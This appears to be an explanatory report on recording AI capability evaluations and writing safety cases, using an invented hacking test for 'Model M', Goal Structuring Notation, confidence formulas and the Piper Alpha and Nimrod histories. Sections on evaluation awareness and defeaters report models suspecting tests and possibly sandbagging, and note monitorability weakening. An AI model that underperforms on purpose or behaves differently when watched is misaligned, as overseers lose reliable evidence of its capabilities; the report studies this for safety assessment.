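    "source_type": "evaluation_run",
    "evaluator_relationship": "first_party"
  },
  "eval_library": {"name": "in-house", "version": "2.3"},
  "model_info": {
    "id": "example-lab/model-m",
    "snapshot": "2026-09-01",
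    "safeguards": "off"
  },
  "evaluation_results": [{
    "evaluation_name": "hacking-60",
    "source_data": {"source_type": "other", "version": "1.4"},
    "metric_config": {
      "metric": "share_of_tasks_solved",
      "lower_is_better": false,
      "grader": "exact match with hidden string"
    },
    "score_details": {
      "score": 0.30,
      "n_samples": 60,
      "interval_95": [0.199, 0.425],
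      "interval_method": "wilson"
    },
    "generation_config": {
      "prompt": "Retrieve the hidden string from the target machine.",
      "scaffold": "in-house-agent 2.1",
      "tools": ["command_line", "python"],
      "temperature": 1.0,
      "max_tokens": 200000,
      "attempts_per_task": 1,
      "internet_access": false
    }
  }]
}
```

The interval comes from Wilson's formula, which works better than the simplest textbook method when the sample is small or the score is close to 0% or 100%. Here *p* is the share of tasks solved (0.30), *n* is the number of tasks (60), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

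```text
centre     = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)
           = (0.300 + 0.032) / 1.064
           = 0.312

half-width = z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) / (1 + z²/n)
           = 1.96 × √( 0.00350 + 0.00027 ) / 1.064
           = 0.113

interval   = 0.312 ± 0.113, or about 20% to 43%
```

If the 60 tasks are like a random sample from a much larger set of similar tasks, Model M's success rate on that larger set is plausibly between 20% and 43%. If a successor solved 22 tasks, the improvement might be due to chance. A successor that solved 40 would have an interval from 54% to 77%, which is too large an improvement to attribute to chance. Narrowing Model M's interval to about five percentage points either side would take roughly 320 tasks. The formula accounts only for chance in which tasks were selected, so it can't correct for a bad prompt or a weak scaffold.

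Nobody outside the company can repeat the test, because the record doesn't give the address of the set of 60 tasks. The address belongs in `source_data`, but the record is valid without it because the value "other" is the schema's category for private or custom datasets. An outsider could make up for the missing token limit by trying several and seeing how much the score changed. They could also write their own scaffold, though the result might differ.

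### When the questions have to stay secret

The company may have good reasons to leave the address out. If it publishes the tasks, they may end up in the training data of later models, which could then score well from memory. In biology, the questions and answers might help someone make a weapon.

Other researchers want the questions published. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes a schema called OpenEval, which requires each question's entry to include its text and the reference material for grading it. That would let outsiders check the grading and find faulty questions, but a developer couldn't fill in such a record for a secret test without revealing the test.

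A tiered record is a compromise that follows STREAM's rule for sensitive details, under which an independent body receives the details and provides a statement for the report. The public version has the score, the number of questions and any settings that are safe to disclose. Only the independent body receives the questions and any methods for getting past safeguards. STREAM gives full credit for details withheld in this way. Readers still have to trust the statement, and whether anyone can prove that a test ran is a separate problem.

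A redacted test question can still give readers a lot of useful information. STREAM's invented example hides the pathogen, the genetic change and the laboratory steps. It still shows that the question calls for a detailed protocol and is of roughly average difficulty, and that a good answer includes four protocol steps (about 600 words) and three containment procedures (about 450 words). Reed and colleagues argue that publishing one such example is much less likely to contaminate training data than publishing the whole test.

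Every Eval Ever handles redaction less neatly. Its optional question-by-question file can include a hash, a short code computed from the text of the question and its reference answer. Two evaluators could compare hashes to confirm that they had used the same questions without revealing them. But the file also requires the input itself, so a row with only the hash would fail validation. A developer could presumably type "withheld" in that field and pass, but a proper redaction field for the reason and the outside reviewer's name would be much better.

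### When the model suspects a test

A record can be accurate in every field and still give a poor idea of how the model behaves in ordinary use, because the model may have realised that it was being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that when the institute tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A good result in those tests is therefore weaker evidence of what the model would do when it thought the situation was real.

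Suspecting a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. Anthropic's own audit used tools that examine a model's internal workings, and counted only cases where awareness of the test appeared to shape a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, by this measure, awareness affected Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier Claude models. The two percentages come from different tests and measure different things, so they don't conflict. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, does list as a limitation that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe".

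In a test of ability such as Model M's, a model that recognised the exercise might score higher by trying harder than it would in real use, or lower by failing on purpose to seem less dangerous. The main fields of Every Eval Ever don't cover whether the model suspected a test, although a contributor could note it in the extra details for each question. A better record would include the share of runs in which the model seemed to suspect a test, how the evaluators detected this, and separate scores for those runs and the rest.

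Models' suspicions may become harder to measure, because a search of transcripts will miss them if models stop writing them down. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the UK AISI figures, found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected.

Even a reliable count of the runs in which a model suspected a test wouldn't show how suspicion affected its score. Suppose Model M suspected a test in 40 of its 60 runs, and solved the task in 8 of those 40 and in 10 of the other 20. Suspicion might have made it hold back, or the harder tasks might have looked more artificial. To tell these explanations apart, the company would have to run the same tasks again in a more realistic setting, check that the model's suspicion had fallen, and compare the scores.

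## Safety cases written in Goal Structuring Notation

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An evaluation record can contain an exact account of what happened in a test, and a safety case is meant to add the reasons for concluding that the model is safe enough to release. Companies in nuclear power, aviation and other hazardous industries have written safety cases for decades, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes them for the most advanced AI systems. Under that proposal, neither a collection of relevant test results nor a checklist of good practice qualifies as a safety case, because the developer has to explain why the evidence is sufficient.

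Safety cases were almost entirely prose until researchers at the University of York developed a diagram language for them, according to the university's *The Goal Structuring Notation*. They began work on the language, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), in the early 1990s. By 2014, about three quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case written in GSN, according to figures cited in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

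### Six elements and two kinds of link

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) defines six elements, each with its own shape.

| Element | Shape | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim, written as a sentence that could be true or false | "Model M solves fewer than 27 of the 60 tasks" |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | The reasoning that connects a goal to the smaller goals below it | "Argue separately over known and new kinds of attack" |
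| Solution | Circle | A reference to a piece of evidence | "Evaluation record of 14 September 2026" |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | The scope of a claim, or the meaning of its terms | "Model M, version of 1 September 2026" |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement that the author deliberately leaves without support | "Every attack is of a known kind or a new kind" |
| Justification | Oval marked J | The author's reason for choosing a claim or a line of argument | "Government specialists agreed on the choice of attack" |

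A SupportedBy link has a solid arrowhead and runs from a goal to the smaller goals, strategy or solution that support it. It can also run from a strategy to a goal, but not from a strategy directly to a solution, so every piece of evidence has to support a definite claim. An InContextOf link has a hollow arrowhead and attaches a context, assumption or justification to a goal or strategy. A context or assumption also applies to the whole argument below that point, so disproving an assumption near the top of the diagram may put most of the case in doubt.

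SupportedBy links must not form a loop, because a goal would then be used as support for itself. An author who hasn't yet argued for a goal can mark it with a hollow diamond, meaning "undeveloped". The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group stresses that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true. GSN is useful because other people can see how the argument works and dispute a particular step.

### A safety case for Model M

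*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could argue that a model is too weak at hacking to cause unacceptable harm. This is an inability argument, so it must hold even if the model has no safeguards. Model M's record is suitable evidence because the testers switched the safeguards off.

Here is a shortened version for Model M. The pass mark of 27 and the supporting documents are invented.

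```text
G1  Model M does not materially help an attacker.
      C1   Model M, version of 1 September 2026, sold as an online service
      C2   To "materially help" is to raise an attacker to a higher tier of skill.
      S1   Argue separately over known and new kinds of attack
             A1   Every attack is of a known kind or a new kind.
             Leads to G2 and G3

G2  Model M does not materially help with known kinds of attack.
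      S2   Argue over the easiest attack that could do serious harm
             J1   Government specialists agreed on the choice of attack.
             Leads to G4

G3  New kinds of attack using Model M will not do unacceptable harm.
      Sn1  Monitoring plan
      Sn2  Procedure for revising the safety case
      Sn3  Procedure for taking Model M offline

G4  Model M cannot raise a technical non-expert to apprentice level
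    at breaking into critical infrastructure.
      S3   Argue from practice tasks to real attacks
             Leads to G5, G6 and G7

G5  A score below 27 would rule out that much help in a real attack.
      Sn4  Expert review of the 60 tasks
      Sn5  Scores of human apprentices on the same tasks

G6  Model M solves fewer than 27 of the 60 tasks.
      Sn6  Evaluation record: 18 of 60

G7  The test brought out as much skill as an attacker could.
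      Sn7  Log of the prompts and tools that the testers tried
```

The template ranks attackers in seven tiers, from a novice with no technical skills to a well-resourced state. A "technical non-expert" is someone like a data analyst who has up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. A "cybersecurity apprentice" has worked in the field for one to three years. The company could set the pass mark by giving the 60 tasks to apprentices whose only aid is internet search.

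S2 keeps the case to a manageable size. A model that can't help with the easiest serious attack is unlikely to help with a harder one, so the company doesn't have to test every combination of attacker, method and target. But it must pick the right attack. Goemans and colleagues warn that governments may keep some methods secret for national security reasons, and suggest working with national cybersecurity authorities.

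The original template uses a simpler language called Claims Arguments Evidence, so the GSN version above is a translation. Claims become goals, arguments become strategies and evidence becomes solutions. A "side-claim", a condition that must hold for a step in the argument to work, is harder to translate. It needs a goal such as G5 if the template gives evidence for it, as it does for the choice of tasks; otherwise an assumption such as A1 is enough.

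### Attacking the case

The test result looks solid because Model M's 95% interval, about 20% to 43%, is below the pass mark of 45% (27 out of 60). The weakest claim in the argument is G7, that the test brought out as much skill as an attacker could.

Model M had one attempt at each task, while the attacker has several weeks. Even if an attempt cost $20, a budget of $1,000 would pay for 50 of them. Extra attempts might not help, but if Model M had a 30% chance on each attempt, a second try at every task would bring its expected score to about 31, which is over the pass mark. The company hasn't tested this, so it can't support G7. S3 needs G5, G6 and G7 together, so G4 loses its support, and so do G2 and G1. Model M might still be harmless, but this case no longer gives a good reason to think so.

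More attempts wouldn't completely fix G7, because the test also ruled out internet access and human help. A data analyst who noticed that Model M was stuck might help it continue with a hint. Goemans and colleagues therefore describe tests in which a person can step in, and experiments in which people attempt the tasks with the model's help. For the most demanding cases, they want testers to keep improving the prompts and tools, and to train the model on solved examples, until further effort brings little gain. An independent reviewer should then read the transcripts.

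A "defeater" is an objection that could defeat part of the argument, and the paper recommends writing defeaters into the diagram. One example is that a company eager to release a model may choose tasks that the model does badly on. Another is sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms in a test. The paper's 2024 assessment was that the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of this. That assessment is two years old, and recent models often suspect that they are being tested.

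G3, the claim about new kinds of attack, is also vulnerable. Feakins and colleagues criticise the template for supporting it with evidence alone and no argument. The criticism is fair, although GSN allows a solution directly below a goal. Sn1, Sn2 and Sn3 are plans, which may show that the company intends to respond to a new attack, but not that it would respond in time. Goemans and colleagues themselves note that harm could outpace the monitoring, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

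The argument that a model is unable to cause the harm probably no longer works for the leading models of late 2026, since Claude models have already broken into real organisations' systems during tests. Developers of these models would have to argue instead that safeguards prevent the harm, or that the model would reliably refuse to cause it even though it could. Goemans and colleagues mention both alternatives but chose inability because it was the simplest and best understood.

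### Turning the diagram into data

Software can do very little with a GSN diagram that exists only as a picture. The *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026), or SACM, is a standard for storing the argument as data. It is published by the Object Management Group, which sets standards for software modelling. ("Assurance case" is a broader term than "safety case" and also covers arguments about security and other properties.) A metamodel, much like a schema, defines what kinds of object a file can contain and how they can connect. SACM is available as a document for people and an XML file for tools. The first version appeared in 2013. The current formal version, 2.3, dates from October 2023, and a beta of 2.4 came out in September 2026.

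*ACCESS* (2024), a proposal for building safety-critical systems around their assurance cases, describes how SACM divides a case into packages. A terminology package would hold the definition of "materially help", an artifact package Model M's evaluation record, and an argument package the goals and the links between them. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019) explains how to translate both GSN and Claims Arguments Evidence diagrams into SACM, so two companies that prefer different diagram languages could exchange files.

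SACM's own XML is much more elaborate, but this simplified JSON gives the idea:

```json
[
  {
    "id": "G6",
    "type": "goal",
    "statement": "Model M solves fewer than 27 of the 60 tasks.",
    "supported_by": ["Sn6"]
  },
  {
    "id": "Sn6",
    "type": "solution",
    "evidence": "hacking-60/model-m/2026-09-14",
    "model_snapshot": "2026-09-01",
    "review_by": "2027-03-14"
  }
]
```

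The "evidence" field contains the identifier of Model M's evaluation record. A reader who doubts G6 can look up that record and see that the model had one attempt per task.

Parts of a safety case may be too sensitive to publish. The Object Management Group's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, v2.3*, defines an interface in which authors list the parts of an argument they choose to disclose to outsiders. The company could publish all seven goals and withhold the expert review, which might describe the tasks in detail.

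In 2024 *ACCESS* noted that the SACM standard had the concepts needed to express a complete assurance case as data, but that no existing method or tool produced one.

### What software can check

Once the case is data, software can look for several kinds of fault.

| Fault | How software could find it | Example in Model M's case |
|---|---|---|
| Missing support | Look for a goal with nothing below it and no "undeveloped" mark | Someone deletes Sn7 and leaves G7 bare |
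| Circular links | Follow the SupportedBy links down from each goal and see whether they return to it | G5 relies on G4, which already relies on G5 |
| Forbidden link | Compare each link with the permitted list | S3 points straight to Sn6 |
| Expired evidence | Compare the review date with today's date | Nobody has repeated the hacking test by 14 March 2027 |
| Changed model version | Compare the version in C1 with the version in each piece of evidence | The company releases an update in November and keeps the September result |

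The first three checks need only the diagram, but the last two also need dates and version numbers from outside the argument. Evaluation records in a standard format help with those two. *ACCESS* describes a similar arrangement for engineering, in which an assurance case contains rules that software runs against the system's design models.

Such software can't check whether the evidence supports the claim. If someone attached Model M's score on a spelling test to G6, with the right version and a recent date, the case would pass all five checks in the table. A language model would probably detect that mistake. The original case for Model M would also have passed the checks, but the weakness in G7 is much harder to judge because a reviewer has to know what an attacker could do with several weeks and $1,000.

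### Cases that update themselves

A dynamic safety case links its claims to live measurements so that the argument reflects changes in the system or its surroundings. C1 could take the version number from the company's release software. G3 could draw on a daily count of accounts blocked for attempted hacking and change to "unsupported" if the count passed a limit.

Buhl and colleagues give an example of conditions that such a system could track. Their sketch of a safety case allows for one year of expected improvement from better prompts and scaffolds, and for additional training using a certain share of the computing power used in the original training. Once the model exceeds either allowance, the developer must prepare a new case. Software can easily monitor the date and the amount of training, but measuring the improvement from prompts and scaffolds would require new tests.

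A live link is useful only if someone responds to it. The template's procedures for revising the case and taking the model offline are meant to ensure this, but Buhl et al. and Goemans et al. both had in mind models that a company runs on its own servers. A company can't recall copies of a model it has released for download. Goemans et al. conclude that the safety case for an open model may need to account for events further in the future.

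### How confident should a reader be?

Every goal in Model M's safety case is either supported or unsupported, but a reviewer would be more confident in some goals than in others. One way to record these differences is to give each goal a probability and use those probabilities to calculate the probability of the conclusion.

Take ten claims, all of which must be true for the argument to work, and give each a 95% chance of being true:

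```text
If the claims are independent:   0.95^10         = 0.599, or about 60%
In the worst case:               1 − (10 × 0.05) = 0.50,  or 50%
```

Confidence in the whole argument is lowest, at 50%, when no two claims are ever false together, because each then adds its full 5% of doubt. If the claims were always true or false together, confidence would be 95%. A reviewer who doesn't know how the claims are related can therefore only say that it lies between 50% and 95%. To guarantee 95% for the whole argument, each claim would need 99.5%.

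Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend both calculations for Assurance 2.0, their method of writing assurance cases, but *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) no longer recommends them for general use. The results get lower with each layer of argument, so a large case always scores badly, and the results barely depend on how the argument works. An extra claim should sometimes raise confidence, as when testing and a separate analysis of the code both suggest that a program has no serious bugs.

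Multiplication still seems right for G5, G6 and G7, because each covers a different way for the argument to fail. A reviewer who had 80%, 95% and 50% confidence in them and treated them as independent would have 38% confidence in the step to G4. Most of the doubt comes from G7, so the company would gain far more from repeating the test with extra attempts than from adding tasks to narrow the interval.

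A figure of 38% does not mean that Model M has a 62% chance of being dangerous. It is the chance that this part of the argument works, and a model can be safe even when the argument for its safety is bad. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula that separates the two:

```text
overall risk = P × (risk if the argument is right)
             + (1 − P) × (risk if the argument is wrong)
```

Here *P* is confidence in the argument. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues limits the chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people to one in ten million per year. Suppose a developer is 99% sure of an argument that its model meets this limit, and that the risk would be one in a thousand per year if the argument were wrong. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000 per year, a hundred times the limit, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the argument is wrong. Goemans and colleagues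 avoided a numerical limit on the grounds that nobody can currently measure the risks of frontier AI reliably enough to apply one.

### Counterexamples to the confidence formulas

Researchers have proposed many more sophisticated ways to calculate confidence. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve of them for NASA. They changed a few inputs in the original examples to look for implausible answers, and found them for nine of the twelve methods. Two of the others had no worked example that they could reproduce, and the last one's example was unsuitable for this kind of test.

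One method scores how sufficient the evidence is. Graydon and Holloway applied it to a system with 21 hazards (conditions that could lead to an accident) and good evidence that the designers had dealt with all of them. The score was 0.801. When they made the evidence for one hazard very bad, the score fell only to 0.765, because the evidence for the other 20 was still good. They then relabelled 19 of the well-supported hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system, and the score fell to 0.079.

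Another method based confidence that a system was safe partly on confidence that its list of hazards was complete. When Graydon and Holloway lowered confidence in the list from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence in the system's safety fell only from about 90% to 86%. Hardly anyone would be 86% sure that a system was safe if they thought its list of hazards was almost certainly incomplete.

A third method uses a questionnaire about the people who recorded the hazards, including whether someone independent checked the record and whether there is information about the staff's competence. Graydon and Holloway imagined two engineers with long histories of incompetence, one of whom checks the other's work. Both answers would be yes, because evidence of incompetence counts as information about competence, so the method could rate the record as highly trustworthy. Any schema with a yes-or-no field for "competence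 documented" would have the same flaw.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their new method avoids these errors because reviewers must first decide whether the argument is sound. Reviewers would reject a case with an almost certainly incomplete hazard list before anyone calculated a number. For the less extreme versions, the method's formula gives much more sensible results: 76.5% when confidence in the list is 85%, and 89.9% when it is 99.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the relabelling of hazards contrived, because a reviewer would normally have less confidence in each small claim than in the large one it came from.

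This is a reasonable defence, but it leaves the difficult part to the reviewers. Graydon and Holloway wanted evidence that different people using a method get similar results and that systems with high scores have fewer accidents, which new formulas can't provide. Until someone produces that evidence, a confidence field in a safety case is best read as a reviewer's opinion, and is more useful for finding the weakest claim than for deciding whether to release a model.

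### Should AI developers write safety cases at all?

Buhl and colleagues argue that safety cases suit frontier AI because nobody yet knows which precautions are sufficient. A regulator that wrote detailed rules might require the wrong tests and then take years to correct them. With a safety case, the developer chooses its own methods and has to show that they work. This puts the burden of proof on the party with the most information, and writing the argument down may expose gaps the developer had missed. Only a few companies build frontier models, so the cost of preparing and reviewing the cases would be limited.

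Safety cases also have disadvantages. A safety case may be long, technical and partly secret, so outsiders would find it harder to check than compliance with a public rule. Approval depends on the regulator's judgement, and a weak case may be approved. There is little evidence that safety cases work in other industries, although most people who use them think they do.

This flexibility limits what a common data format can achieve. Two developers could publish valid SACM files that share almost no claims, because each argued its case differently. A program could check each file for gaps, but it couldn't rank the models by safety.

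Feakins and colleagues, who work at York, where GSN began, want AI developers to write safety cases but think the field has neglected the practice behind the term. In safety engineering, engineers start a safety case during design and continue it until the system is retired. They list the hazards, remove those they can and reduce the rest, and a named person accepts whatever risk remains. Much of the work on frontier AI, by contrast, consists of checking whether tests of a finished model have revealed anything dangerous. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aviation, where a plane is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not merely because it didn't crash in tests.

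They add that supporters of AI safety cases cite the use of safety cases in other industries as a reason to expect them to work for AI. That reason no longer holds if AI developers leave out the methods those industries rely on.

Their own GSN example starts from the goal that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. It addresses two hazards: deceptive alignment, where a model only appears to share its developers' aims, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The argument for each hazard covers development, deployment and the period after release. A version for Model M might include a goal that the shortened case above lacks, about removing hacking material from the training data.

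The criticism fits the cyber template better than it fits the work of Buhl and colleagues, who briefly recommend using a safety case throughout a system's life. Goemans and colleagues state that their template is for deployment decisions. The comparison with aircraft is also limited, because engineers can predict a good deal about a wing from its design, but AI developers can't yet predict a model's capabilities from how they trained it. Evidence from development would strengthen a safety case, but most of the argument would still have to rest on tests.

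Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose criticism Feakins and colleagues discuss, would prefer developers to focus on gathering evidence and publishing reports on risk. He worries about how arguing for a fixed conclusion affects people's reasoning. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risk from the start. But someone who sets out to prove "Model M does not materially help an attacker" still has a reason to stop looking for evidence once the diagram is full. Writing the defeaters into the case would help, particularly if the person looking for them doesn't work on the product.

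### What the laboratories have promised

According to Feakins and colleagues, Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks, the policies that set out how each company will manage severe risks. Anthropic has also published sketches of what parts of a safety case might contain for more dangerous future models. UK AISI made safety cases a research programme in 2024, and its staff helped write several of the published templates.

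Feakins and colleagues list 13 documents on the subject from laboratories, UK AISI and research groups. The documents are a mix of company policies, proposals, templates, sketches and worked examples. The cyber template and the York example appear as diagrams in papers, so anyone running the checks described above would first have to enter the boxes and links into a tool.

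## How safety cases have worked in other industries

British nuclear operators have written formal safety cases since 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues, but there is much better evidence about two later uses. One is offshore oil and gas, where the regulator studied the effects of its own scheme. The other is the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft, which already had a finished safety case when a Nimrod caught fire in 2006, killing everyone on board.

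### Piper Alpha and the duty to submit a case

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Offshore Technology's *Piper Alpha Disaster* traces the first leak to maintenance work on a pump and a related safety valve. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led a 13-month inquiry and made 106 recommendations. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) quotes the first recommendation, that the law should require operators to submit a safety case for each installation.

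The resulting regulations took effect in May 1993. After November 1995, nobody could legally run an installation in British waters unless the regulator had accepted its safety case. In it, the operator had to show that it managed safety adequately and had reduced the risk of major accidents as far as was reasonably practicable.

The Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) describes how the regulator handled the safety cases it received. Its assessors first raised concerns informally, then sent the operator a written "issue note". The operator had to resolve a Level 1 note before the regulator would accept the case, while a Level 2 note might prevent acceptance. Senior managers made the final decision and sent it to the operator and the workers' representatives. The assessors then used the case to plan inspections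 of that installation, so that inspectors could check whether the operator had done the work it promised.

By March 1995, the regulator had sent 13 Level 1 notes and 575 Level 2 notes. In a sample of cases, about 10% of the notes led to a tangible improvement, such as an engineering change. Another 45% led the operator to clarify its argument, and the remaining 45% to supply more information. Among the more substantial improvements, one operator replaced six mooring lines on a floating platform, and another agreed to protect the route to its lifeboats from heat. One owner could not show that the risks of its drilling rig were tolerable, so it withdrew the safety case and stopped offering the rig in Britain.

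About nine in ten notes changed only the paperwork. The regulator argued that this figure understates the scheme's effect, because companies that expect a close reading will fix problems before submitting anything. That is plausible, but the regulator was assessing its own scheme and had no way to measure how often this happened.

### Did the platforms become safer?

The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison covers 13 installations whose safety cases included enough figures. The regulator multiplied each worker's yearly risk of death by the number of workers, including those on leave ashore. One steel platform from 1978 had 155 people on board, each with a yearly risk of 3.9 in 1,000. Counting the second crew on leave, that comes to about 1.2 expected deaths a year, which the planned safety work would cut to about 0.26.

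Expected deaths across the 13 installations fell from 4 a year to 1.19, a reduction of about 70%. Operators and their contractors calculated these figures rather than counting real accidents, and for the lower one they assumed that they would finish all the planned work. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the improvement, and their owners were rebuilding them partly for commercial reasons. One small installation, which people visited only for maintenance, had the highest risk per person of the 13, and its safety case showed no reduction.

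It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the safety cases. Companies began modifying their platforms straight after the fire, some because they expected the new regulations. A separate law in 1989 required emergency valves on pipelines. The safety case rules applied to every installation in British waters, so there was no control group.

Accident statistics don't settle the question either, because a few disasters account for so many of the deaths. *Offshore Safety Management Systems* notes this problem in the North Sea figures. If a disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha happened once every 20 years on average, there would be about a 60% chance of a decade without one even if safety hadn't improved.

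Companies and workers were mostly positive. Researchers from Aberdeen University surveyed 21 companies for the regulator, and nine said that the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Ten of the other 12 mainly credited Cullen's report. Of 1,102 offshore workers, 72% felt more confident that someone was managing or reducing the risks. But nearly a quarter of the workers thought a safety case was a set of instructions from the regulator, so the workforce's confidence is weak evidence that the safety cases were good.

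By the end of 1995, the offshore industry had spent between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion on compliance, or about £6 million for each of the 216 existing installations. This included engineering work as well as documents. Managers were complaining about bureaucracy by then. According to Hazards Forum's *Risk regulation and innovation*, offshore safety cases are now 400 to 800 pages long, and very few of the workers they are meant to protect will ever read one.

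### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, the reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led the official review, which the government published as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

He concluded that fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling, collected in an enclosed bay low in the fuselage and ignited on a hot pipe. According to the Society of Petroleum Engineers' account of the accident, the pipe was part of the cross-feed duct, which let the crew restart one engine with hot air from another. The danger had built up over 20 years. The manufacturer fitted the duct in about 1969, connected extra equipment to it in about 1979 and added permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

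New rules in 2002 made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft, and work on the Nimrod's was already under way. BAE Systems, the successor to the original manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, which were meant to identify and assess the hazards. A Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third, which dealt with the remaining hazards. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

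According to the review's executive summary, republished in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the safety case included the fatal hazard, a fire caused by the cross-feed duct, as Hazard H73. But BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was both. The ministry's team later rated it "Tolerable". Army Technology reported that the team's leader told the inquest they had graded an explosion in the bay as "improbable", and that a higher grade would have led to further action. The safety case also failed to address the bay's lack of a fire suppression system.

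Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a careful one would have prevented the accident.

### Why the reviewers signed it

At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. The ministry's team had put a fairly junior person in charge of the project and did not read the company's reports carefully. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the crucial meeting, then approved the work without reading any of the reports. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility and apologised for failings in how it applied its own procedures.

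The ministry was also under pressure to cut costs by 20% in five years, and repeated reorganisations distracted its staff from safety. But Haddon-Cave thought the error fatal to the whole process was the belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This was bad reasoning because the permanent refuelling equipment was only about 12 years old when work on the safety case began, so much of that record came from aircraft without one of the main sources of danger. There was also a direct warning in November 2004, four months before the safety case was finished, when a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod.

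The people who flew and maintained the Nimrod aircraft were the most likely to have noticed the danger, but Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalls that none of those at its home base helped to write its safety case, and very few of them knew it existed.

If BAE Systems had delivered its list of hazards as data, a program could have counted the open ones, and the ministry would have known in 2004 that the work was unfinished. The program would have missed the later mistake, because once the ministry's team had entered "Tolerable" for H73, the record would have been complete even though the rating was wrong.

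Haddon-Cave found similar problems in other military safety cases. Consultants produced long documents that gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and in some firms secretaries filled in the standard format. Auditors checked compliance with the process but not the quality of the argument. Lord Cullen had heard similar criticisms of railway safety cases when he led the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash. One witness told him that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what happened in practice.

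### Haddon-Cave's remedy

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he still called "invaluable" in 2017. He recommended one concise case for each type of aircraft, backed by a single register of risks. The armed forces or their regulator would write and maintain the case themselves, with a major role for the people who flew and repaired the aircraft. He also wanted to rename it a "risk case", to remind the people writing it that their job was to manage risk and not to assume safety.

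Haddon-Cave (2009) reports in *Nimrod Review* that the ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. The new name, "risk cases", did not last. Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry reviewed and rejected risk cases, and its aviation regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, still uses the term "Air System Safety Case". The regulator's manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, has a chapter on common pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod case. The Office for Nuclear Regulation also gives its inspectors a list of the Nimrod shortcomings. Inspectors therefore know what to look for, but the warnings help only if inspectors have time to read the safety case.

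### Does arguing for safety bias the author?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the method itself is at fault. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) is the best-known criticism of safety cases. Her main concern is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer who has to show that a Nimrod is safe will collect test certificates and point to its flying record, whereas one who has to work out how it might catch fire will look for places where fuel pipes run close to hot pipes.

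Leveson thinks the bias can spread to the regulator. Andrew Rae, a safety researcher, summarised her argument in the System Safety Mailing List's *NYTimes* thread (2014): a regulator who reads a safety case may adopt its authors' way of thinking when it should be their adversary. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist, replied by asking why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer badly from the same problem. One difference is that those engineers mostly check designs against detailed rules, which leaves less room for a persuasive argument to mislead them.

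Leveson has also pointed out that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates than others. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* says this claim attracted the most attention. The higher rates don't show that safety cases do harm. Drilling for oil is dangerous under any rules, and Britain imposed safety cases on the industry because it had just had a disaster.

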